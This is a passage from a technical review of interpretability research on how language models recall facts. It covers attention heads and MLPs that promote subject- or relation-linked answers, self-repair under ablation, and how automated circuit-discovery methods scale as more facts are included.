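The MLPs at the last token behave much like relation heads but promote a wider range of answers. When the prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower's country, their summed output most strongly promotes Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia, and France isn't in the top 50. These findings cover only the MLPs' direct effect on the logits. For some relations, the MLPs also affect the answer indirectly in a way that depends on the subject, and Chughtai and colleagues don't explain this indirect effect.

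### Why subject heads misfire

A subject head could avoid adding an unwanted attribute only by not attending to the subject's name. Chughtai and colleagues compared several subject heads across prompts about Jordan's sport, country, language and other attributes, and found that the heads attended substantially to his name whichever attribute the prompt asked for.

A few heads do respond to the request. Head 2 in layer 17, which extracts countries and cities, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for either. The Marie Curie example requires this kind of joint dependence, but the researchers found only a handful of cases, all about countries.

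Subject heads can also extract the wrong thing. When head 17 in layer 17, which extracts countries, reads Michael Jordan's vector, it promotes "Jordan" and "Nile". Some of these unwanted attributes reach the final ranking. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the model ranks "football" first and "quarterback" fifth, ahead of "hockey".

### Subject information in the relation's words

The split by token shows where a head reads information, which may not be where it came from. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the token "sport" comes after the name, so earlier heads can copy facts about Jordan into its vector. A later head that reads "sport" then picks up those facts, and the method attributes them to the relation. Chughtai and colleagues call this subject-to-relation propagation.

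They tested for propagation in mixed heads by stopping all but the last of the relation's tokens from attending to the subject. If propagation matters, blocking this attention should lower the right answer's rank in the part of a head's output that comes from the relation. Across 18 combinations of a head and a prompt, the average rank worsened from 1,278 to 1,446, but nearly all of this drop came from one combination in which the right answer already ranked below 22,000th. Without that combination, the average drop is nine places. The rank fell in 11 of the 18 cases, rose in three and stayed the same in four, so the evidence for propagation in these heads is positive but modest.

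The evidence is clearer in Pythia 6.9B. Head 6 in layer 26 attends only to the relation but can extract basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete, so it had been receiving the athlete's sport from an earlier step. In this larger model, recall is partly a sequence of steps, and relation heads depend on the subject. The researchers expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits.

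### How much each mechanism contributes

Across the dataset, Chughtai and colleagues attribute 18% of the right answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLPs. They left out several components that lower that logit, so the percentages aren't shares of everything that affects it.

They also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits and measured the increase in loss. The results for four of the relations are:

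| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays in the league called the | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

A different mechanism matters most in each row. For sports, removing the MLPs' contribution reduces the typical probability of the right answer from about 51% to 2%, while removing the subject heads' contribution reduces it only to 45%. Mixed heads also carry information from the subject, which may be why recall of sports depends so little on pure subject heads.

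### Self-repair

The researchers removed only direct contributions because ordinary ablation can trigger self-repair, in which later components change their output and make up for part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from another prompt. In some cases, a later attention layer then promoted the answer more strongly. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

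Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the answer's logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In their experiments, self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the right answer's logit.

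Possibly 30% of self-repair occurs without any change in later heads or MLPs. The model rescales the final vector by its length before it computes the logits. Removing a head's output usually shortens this vector, so the rescaling makes all the other contributions larger.

Ablating subject heads in the normal way would therefore understate their contribution. Removing only their direct contribution avoids this problem, but direct logit attribution measures the same quantity, so the losses in the table aren't an independent check on the attribution. The losses show how much these contributions matter to the final answer, but not how well the model could recall facts with one mechanism missing, since other parts of the model might compensate.

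Self-repair also means that the mechanisms are not fully independent. Their contributions to the logits add up, apart from rescaling, but the size of one contribution can depend on another. Adding up the effects of ablating each mechanism separately could therefore give the wrong total.

### Contributions that later layers erase

Direct logit attribution counts what a component writes towards an answer, even if a later component removes it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer model in which six heads in the third layer together erased about 90% of what one head in the first layer had written. In a prompt about something on the top or bottom of a cupboard, the first-layer head appeared to favour "bottom" under attribution. But its apparent contribution stayed the same when the researchers gave it unrelated text,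 so it can't have computed the answer from the prompt.

This was one head in a small model, but the same problem could affect the relation heads in Pythia. Two prominent ones are in layers 13 and 14, and more than half of the model's layers come after them. Swapping their outputs between athletes tested whether they carry information about the athlete, but not whether later layers erase their contribution. The contributions of late heads are less likely to be erased because fewer layers follow them. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining attribution with activation patching.

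### A dataset that suits addition

The prompts cover only ten relations, with 6 to 15 subjects each, and at least one prompt wrongly gives Charles Darwin a professorship. More importantly, Chughtai and colleagues avoided ambiguous answers, so most of their relations have answers of a clear type, such as a sport, a city or a country. Adding "related to the subject" and "of the right type" works best in these cases. The dataset has no pairs of relations like "was born in" and "worked in", where addition should fail. The results therefore show that these models use addition for facts that suit it, but not how common such facts are.

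### Kinds or a continuum

Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the ten-to-one limit is somewhat arbitrary. A head with a ratio of 11 is a subject head and one with a ratio of 9 is a mixed head, yet the ratios of two mixed heads can differ by a factor of up to 100. They maintain that at least subject heads and relation heads are distinct. They counted four "distinct and independent" mechanisms in the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, but refer to several in the later abstract.

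There may be only two kinds of contribution, one that depends on the subject and one that depends on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues themselves describe a mixed head as making two separate updates from different tokens. On this view, the heads lie on a continuum between the two kinds, and the direct effect of the MLPs counts as a contribution that depends on the relation.

The classes also describe how heads behave on only one relation. On 10,000 other factual prompts, head 9 in layer 21, a subject head for sports, also promoted words such as "beer", "stock" and "gun". *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) also reports overlapping roles. On questions with several right answers, such as the cities in a country, most heads contributed moderately to both promoting and suppressing tokens.

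### Evidence from other methods and models

In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) examined heads in GPT-2 XL without relying on logits. They trained a second model to generate texts that would make a head produce nearly the same output as it did for the original prompt. What these texts have in common is probably what the output represents. For example, if they are about various Czech people and places, the head has passed on "Czech" but not which person or place the prompt was about.

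They applied this to 25 heads in the upper half of the model that often contribute to recall. Six almost always carried only information about the relation, and five almost always carried information about the subject. The other 14 switched between the two from prompt to prompt and occasionally carried both. A head that switches like this would count as mixed in Chughtai and colleagues' averages even if it never carried both on the same prompt.

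The heads that read the subject usually passed on its most prominent attribute, whether or not the prompt asked for it. In one prompt about ownership, a head passed on that the subject was related to audio. Huang and colleagues found no reliable sign that the relation determined which attribute these heads extracted. They also offer another explanation for the extraction events that Geva's team counted in whole attention layers. The outputs of several heads in a layer could add up to the requested attribute even if none of the heads selected it.

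Huang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions because they studied only 25 heads, and other heads might respond to the relation. They also had to use a looser similarity standard than in their other language-model experiment, because the second model produced too few varied texts under a strict standard. But their method often identified the same information as direct logit attribution. They take this as a sign that attribution is generally reliable for upper-layer heads in factual recall.

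Chughtai and colleagues found all three types of head for sports and countries in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. Ameisen and colleagues used a different method on a different model, and their graph of the Michael Jordan prompt also has one path that promotes sports in general and another that promotes basketball.

More recent studies use the additive account without testing all of it. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reimplements the classification, because the original code was not public, and applies it to models that are learning new facts. The method counts every head that is neither a subject head nor a relation head as mixed, so it can sort the heads of any model, and doing so is not evidence that the classes are natural. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats additive recall as an established finding. It reports that how much individual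 heads concentrate information about a relation depends on how wide a range of answers the relation allows.

### Which parts grow

In the additive account, some components promote answers associated with the subject, others promote answers that fit the relation, and the model adds up the scores. This description is short, but specifying which components do this for a given prompt makes it longer. Among the ten heads that contribute most, sports have two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads, while countries have four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads. The strengths also vary across relations, as the losses show.

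As with the linear maps, new athletes shouldn't require new heads. A new relation might need few new components if its answers are of a familiar type, because the components that promote countries for one relation could do so for another. Even different types of answer can share components, as with head 31 in layer 13, which is important for both sports and countries. A new type of answer would need components that promote its members, but the number of these components grows with the number of possible answers, not the number of subjects.

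Heads could in principle be shared even more efficiently. Chughtai and colleagues give an example in which two heads serve three attributes, A, B and C. One head contributes A + 2B − 2C and the other A − 2B + 2C. Together they add up to 2A, while the first alone favours B and the second alone favours C. This scheme works only if the relation controls which heads are active, and the researchers found too little of this control in Pythia for such sharing to explain recall.

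The number of components in a circuit depends on how many relations it has to cover. A circuit for sports can leave out heads that matter only for countries, while a circuit for both must include them. A search that pools prompts from many relations might return a large circuit even if each relation uses a small one.

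## Circuits discovered from many facts at once

Researchers chose most of the components in the athlete circuit by hand. Automated circuit discovery searches a whole model instead and accepts any set of prompts, so it should be able to test whether many facts share a small circuit. The circuit it finds depends on how it combines the prompts.

### How a search turns many prompts into one circuit

The search scores each edge, such as the path from an MLP in layer 3 to a head in layer 16, on each prompt. The most direct score is the change in the answer's logit when researchers ablate that edge alone, which takes a separate run of the model for every edge. GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, has about 81,000 edges if each head and each MLP is one node.

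Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate, which *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes briefly. If patching would change an activation from z to z′, then

score ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z

where m is the measure of the model's output. For a single number that would fall from 3 to 1, with a gradient of 0.4, the estimated change in m is −0.8. Two runs of the model and one gradient calculation give the scores for all edges at once. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), this method recovered known circuits about as well as a much slower edge-by-edge search, on three tasks that did not include factual recall. The estimate is exact only if the output responds linearly to the change, so a later variant uses integrated gradients to make it more reliable.

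Rai and colleagues describe the remaining steps, which most methods share. The search averages each edge's score over the n prompts in the dataset,

s(e) = (1/n) Σ s(e; xᵢ)

then ranks the edges and keeps the fewest that reach the faithfulness target on held-out prompts.

Suppose the dataset has 100 athletes. An edge that carries each athlete's sport to the end of the prompt scores 0.3 for every athlete, so its average is 0.3. An edge that matters only for Michael Jordan scores 2 on his prompt and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.02. The search ranks the first edge far above the second, although the second matters more for Jordan. If the scores keep their signs, an edge that helps recall for basketball players and harms it equally for baseball players can average zero.

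Faithfulness is usually an average too. A circuit can score 80% by working perfectly for 80 of 100 athletes and failing completely for the other 20. Both averages favour parts that many facts share, so a search may return a small circuit because it has dropped the parts specific to individual facts.

### Knowledge circuits

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for a separate circuit for each of 14 relations in GPT-2 medium. They used ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which goes through the edges in order and sets each one to zero. If the log probability of the right answer falls by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge for good. Besides facts, the relations covered properties of words (such as antonyms and first letters), common sense and social bias. Their score was the share of prompts with the right answer among the ten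 most likely tokens. The results for the four factual relations are:

| Relation | Edges | Circuit, facts used in the search | Full model, test facts | Circuit, test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

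Each of these circuits has less than 1% of the model's edges. Across all 14 relations, the circuits averaged 0.73 on the facts used in the search, compared with 0.98 for the full model. On test facts they averaged 0.47, slightly above the full model's 0.44.

It is odd that a circuit would outperform the full model it is part of. Yao and colleagues suggest that this happens because the circuit leaves out components that add noise. Another possible explanation is that the circuit promotes French, Spanish, English and other common languages for every country. Because the score is lenient, such a circuit would often have the right language in its top ten without looking up the country. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on every relation, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because a random circuit doesn't respond to the relation either. A better comparison would be a circuit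 that responds to the relation but not the country.

The zero for capitals is also puzzling, because the same paper elsewhere counts all 24 capitals in the dataset among the facts that GPT-2 medium ranks in its top ten. Perhaps the two counts used different prompts.

By that count, the model recalls 310 native languages and only 24 capitals, yet the circuit for native languages has about a fifth as many edges. This is weak evidence that a circuit's size has little to do with the number of facts, because the smaller circuit is also less faithful. The edge counts also partly reflect the choice of threshold, since Yao and colleagues tried three to find a suitable circuit size for each type of knowledge.

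Some heads appeared in several circuits. Head 12 in layer 21 was in the circuits for a city's country, a country's language and the birthplace that a name suggests. Head 14 in layer 7 was in the circuits for official languages and currencies. For a relation between superheroes and people, about 70% of the nodes in the circuit for one direction were also in the circuit for the reverse. The circuits for two-step questions contained 83% of the nodes and 63% of the edges from the circuits for their first step. We should expect high overlap in these cases, because the questions share entities or one contains the other. The paper does not report how much the circuits for all 14 relations overlap.

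### Pruning the weights as well

An edge between whole components can't show whether two facts use different neurons in the same MLP. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, developed a method called DiscoGP that selects individual weights as well as edges. Each weight and each edge in GPT-2 small gets a mask of 0 or 1. Gradient descent trains the masks with three aims:

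- The circuit should give the same answer as the full model.
- The rest of the model, with the circuit removed, should be unable to do the task.
- As few masks as possible should stay at 1.

Yu and colleagues used 9,543 facts from 12 relations, such as native language, manufacturer and capital, and trained a separate circuit for each relation. They also tested grammatical agreement and indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

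| Task | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Circuit's accuracy | Accuracy without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 3.25% | 80.8% | 2.09% | 98.5% | 0.31% |
| Indirect objects | 1.79% | 17.3% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Agreement | 3.08% | 16.9% | 2.98% | 98.0% | 26.0% |

The last two tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The circuits for facts use no larger a share of edges than the other circuits, but they involve nearly five times as many nodes, so whether recall looks compact here depends on whether one counts edges or nodes.

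The circuit is large for the amount of information it stores. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights outside its embeddings, so 3.25% is about 2.8 million weights for a relation with roughly 800 facts. At 2 bits per weight, these could hold more than 400 times the information in those facts, even if every token in the vocabulary were a possible answer. But the circuit also needs weights for reading the prompt and moving information, and the masks may not have found the smallest set.

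The accuracy figures come from test prompts, which matters because a trained mask could memorise answers. The choice of which 3.25% of 85 million weights to keep can encode about 18 million bits. Since each circuit still works on prompts outside its training data, facts with the same relation seem to share many weights. If each fact had its own weights, removing 97% of them should have destroyed most of the facts that the masks were not trained to preserve.

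However, Yu and colleagues trained the masks to reproduce GPT-2 small's own predictions, correct or not. When a small model hasn't stored someone's native language, it may output a common answer such as "English". If the test also used the model's predictions as labels, a circuit could score well by reproducing these default answers. Scoring stored facts separately from default answers would show how much of the transfer concerns stored knowledge.

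ACDC kept a similar share of edges (2.55%) but answered only 0.1% of the factual prompts correctly. Yu and colleagues attribute its failure to patching. When they replaced the subject of a factual prompt with another subject from the same relation, the vectors along the edges kept an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals. They argue that a patched edge therefore still carries much of the original information. But replacing Canada with China should leave most of the vector unchanged because the prompt still asks for a capital, so the similarity doesn't show that information about Canada survives. Because patching changes the vectors so little, one can't compare circuit sizes from studies that use different kinds of ablation.

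The circuits for facts kept far more weights in MLPs than in attention heads, especially in the lower layers. In the upper layers, most of the connections ran from MLPs to heads. This fits the account in which early MLPs enrich the subject and later heads extract the attribute. MLPs contain about two-thirds of the weights to begin with, so part of the difference would appear even with random masks.

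Yu and colleagues measured overlap only between the grammar circuits. Two of these circuits typically shared 15–21% of their combined edges but only 1–6% of their combined weights. Two random sets that each contain 3% of the weights would share about 1.5%, so some pairs of circuits shared no more weights than chance would produce. If factual relations behave the same way, a circuit for many relations would need few extra edges but many extra weights. But the low overlap might also come from the search, which could return different weights each time for the same task.

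### Components that serve one fact or many

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of how components divide between facts. It follows 160 facts from ten relations through the training of OLMo-7B, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, using 40 snapshots from the first third of training and the final model.

Hakimi and colleagues' method starts at the predicted token and works backwards, keeping each connection whose contribution to the next vector exceeds a threshold. It doesn't use ablation, so self-repair can't distort it. They considered that activation patching would take too much compute for so many snapshots, and they did not test how faithful the resulting circuits are.

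They sorted heads by how widely they contribute. A general head is in the circuit for more than 10% of all tokens in the sentences, on average. A relation-answer head passes the same limit only for the answers to some relation, and an answer-specific head passes it only for the answers to individual facts. Between the first snapshot and the final model, the counts changed as follows:

| Heads | First snapshot | Final model |
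|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The final circuits together involve 41% of the model's heads. Nearly a quarter of the active heads are answer-specific, which suggests that a circuit for more facts would include more heads. All 32 MLPs already contribute to the answers, so adding facts could not increase the number of whole MLPs involved.

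The boundary between the last two types depends on the size of the dataset. In a relation with 16 facts whose answers are single tokens, a head in the circuit for one answer has an average of 1/16, or 6%, and counts as answer-specific. A head in the circuits for two answers has an average of 12.5% and counts as a relation-answer head. With 100 facts, a head could be in the circuits for ten of them and still count as answer-specific. So these labels don't mean that 99 heads each store a particular fact.

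The set of prompts stayed the same throughout, so the rise from 113 to 423 active heads came from training. Accuracy first reached 80% after about 100 billion tokens of training for relations such as a company's headquarters, and after nearly 300 billion for relations whose answers are people's names. The number of active heads kept rising after that. The model was also learning other things from its training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing more facts from other changes.

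Answer-specific heads changed the most. Of the heads that were answer-specific in the final model or the preceding snapshot, only 20% were answer-specific in both. But that snapshot came after 838 billion training tokens and the final model after 2.7 trillion, so a head's role may be fairly stable over shorter periods.

### Counting the heads needed to break recall

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, tested recall of 493 facts from ten domains, all with single-token answers. Venkatesh ablated attention heads one after another until a model had lost 80% of its accuracy, both on the facts that model knew and on the facts that all three models in its family knew.

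| Model | Facts it knew | Ablations needed | Facts its family shared | Ablations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 135 | 84 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 36 | 84 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 4 | 84 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 267 | 1 | 230 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 1 | 230 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 330 | 1 | 230 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that recall is spread over many heads in Pythia but concentrated in one head in Qwen2.5, and attributes the difference to grouped-query attention. Each head in Pythia has its own query, key and value matrices. In Qwen2.5, six or seven heads share the same keys and values, so a single ablation can disrupt all of them.

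The difference in fragility does not show that Qwen's circuit for recall is compact. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in layer 0, before any MLP output has reached the residual stream. It can combine the embeddings of neighbouring tokens, but it can't read an attribute that later MLPs haven't yet retrieved. The critical head for indirect object identification is also in layer 0 in both models. The most likely explanation is that the first attention layer prepares the input for almost everything these models do.

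Other models also depend heavily on early attention. In Pythia 2.8B, ablating attention layer 0 or 1 severely damaged recall of athletes' sports, although nobody regards those layers as the whole circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They found that most tasks share early attention, while late layers contain circuits for narrower families of tasks.

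Ablation shows that a component is necessary. To test whether one head is sufficient, Venkatesh would have to keep that head and ablate the others, because removing one head can break recall even when recall depends on many. In Pythia, a high count may instead reflect redundancy, since if two heads can each do the same job, recall fails only after both are removed. Pythia-160M has 144 heads, and recall did not fall by 80% until 135 of them were ablated. So for some of the facts, fewer than a dozen heads were enough, along with the MLPs.

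The number of ablations needed can fall as the number of facts rises. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations for 84 shared facts, but only four for all 357 facts it knew. The larger set contains harder facts, which presumably have fewer backup routes. The number of ablations therefore doesn't measure how much machinery the facts need.

Venkatesh also ablated only attention heads, so the count excludes the MLPs, where most evidence places the lookup. A model could have one critical head and still need thousands of neurons to distinguish its facts.

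Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of attention type. The prompts differed too, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. The shared facts are common only to models within a family, so the 84 and the 230 are different sets.

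The paper gives inconsistent counts of how many ablations it takes to break Qwen2.5-0.5B. The results table lists one, but the text gives eight and treats that as evidence of a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Eight seems more plausible, because ablating all of layer 0 reduced this model's accuracy by only 36%, and the head with the largest effect was in layer 4. If eight is correct, the claim that every Qwen model breaks after one ablation is wrong.

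### When one circuit contains two mechanisms

If a search over many facts did return a small and faithful circuit, would that show a single mechanism? Rai and colleagues tested the general assumption by mixing tasks that a model handles differently. One was addition. Another was entity binding, in which the prompt lists objects and the boxes that contain them, then asks what is in one of the boxes. In Llama 3.1 8B, they searched for circuits with 5% of the model's edges and measured faithfulness on each task:

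| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task's prompts, so the two tasks evidently use different mechanisms. But the mixed circuit does as well on both tasks as the separate circuits do. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. The search had combined the two mechanisms, and this did not show in the faithfulness score.

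All three circuits had the same number of edges. A budget of 5% was evidently enough to include both mechanisms, so a circuit that stays faithful as the dataset grows may have had spare edges from the start. Detecting growth in the circuit requires finding the smallest one that is faithful enough, instead of fixing the size and checking faithfulness.

Prompts for a single task can also need different circuits. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer in one direction could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly overlap.

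The other two tasks were indirect object identification and completing a repeated sequence. None of the four was factual recall, and in all but addition the prompt contains the answer, so these results apply to facts only by analogy. They show that a faithful circuit for capitals and sports together could be two circuits joined, but they don't establish that it would be, or how often a circuit from one relation would transfer to another.

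Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which scores every edge on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar patterns of scores and finds a circuit for each cluster. Applied to facts, it might group them by relation, type of answer or how reliably the model recalls them. But it could not separate the four additive mechanisms, because they act together on the same prompt and clustering only separates prompts.

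### When different circuits do the same thing

Conversely, circuits with different edges may use the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They used common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others, and ran each search three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

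The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, but edges found only with one kind of token also helped with the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also returned different edges, so the search seems to pick one of many circuits that work about equally well. This makes it harder to compare facts by the overlap of their circuits, since the search could return different circuits for two relations merely because it ran twice. Rai and colleagues' results also suggest that overlap is a poor guide, since pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions had a median overlap of 0.54, almost the same as the 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one direction.

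Makou and colleagues checked that their tests can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a token after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that copying and table lookup used different components, the tests found different circuits with different functions. These methods can therefore distinguish a rule from a table, at least in small models.

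They also found that a common shortcut makes circuits look better than they are. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges that the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The measured performance of a 300-edge circuit may therefore depend on thousands of edges outside it.

### A direct test of growth

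None of these studies increased the number of facts while holding the model, the relation and the required faithfulness fixed. A direct test could work like this:

1. Choose a relation with many facts that the model knows, such as the sports of the 1,500 athletes in Pythia 2.8B, and draw nested sets of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 athletes.
2. For each set, find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 80%. Require this for nearly every athlete as well as on average, so that the search can't drop the difficult ones.
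3. Plot the size of the circuit against the number of athletes.
4. Keep the total at 1,000 facts and spread them over 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 relations, so that the number of relations changes while the number of facts does not.

The researchers would need to repeat each search several times with different random sets to show how much the size varies by chance. They should also keep only the selected edges when they measure faithfulness.

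The choice of ablation could decide the result. If they patch the Michael Jordan prompt with activations from "Fact: Babe Ruth plays the sport of", a head that promotes sports in general gives almost the same output in both runs. The search will leave that head out, and the circuit will still work because the patched activations supply the same contribution. This is fine for measuring how the lookup grows as athletes are added. For the fourth step, the patch must also remove the relation, for example by using prompts that ask about something other than sports.

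The unit matters as well. A circuit of whole MLPs could stay the same size for any number of athletes while the facts occupied more and more of its neurons. Counting neurons or weights would avoid this, but such a count also has a ceiling. Suppose that every fact uses the same S neurons, plus a random fraction q of M others. The expected size of a circuit for n facts is then

S + M · (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

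With M = 50,000 and q = 1%, the second term is 500 neurons for one fact, about 4,800 for 10 facts, 31,700 for 100 and 47,500 for 300. Beyond 300 facts, the curve is almost flat because the circuit already contains nearly every neuron. A flat curve is therefore evidence for a shared mechanism only if it levels off well below the total number of neurons.

Factual recall could plausibly use a shared core circuit with additions for particular facts. *Reason to Rote* compared circuits in models trained on a task with some wrong labels. The circuit for producing correct answers was often a subset of the circuit for reproducing the memorised wrong answers.

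Testing each circuit on athletes outside its set would help interpret the curve. If a circuit found on 100 athletes also works for the other 1,400, it contains the parts needed to recall their facts, whatever its size. If it works only for its own 100, recall for the others depends on parts that the search left out. A copying task would be a useful comparison, since its curve should level off early.

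This version of the test measures how a trained model distributes facts it already knows. Researchers could find out what must grow when a model learns more by training copies of one small model on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 invented facts. In each copy, they would look for the smallest circuit that recalls the same 500 facts and the smallest that recalls all the facts the copy has learned. If only the circuit for all the facts grows, the additional facts need parts of their own. If the circuit for the 500 facts grows too, storing more facts has also made the old ones harder to retrieve.
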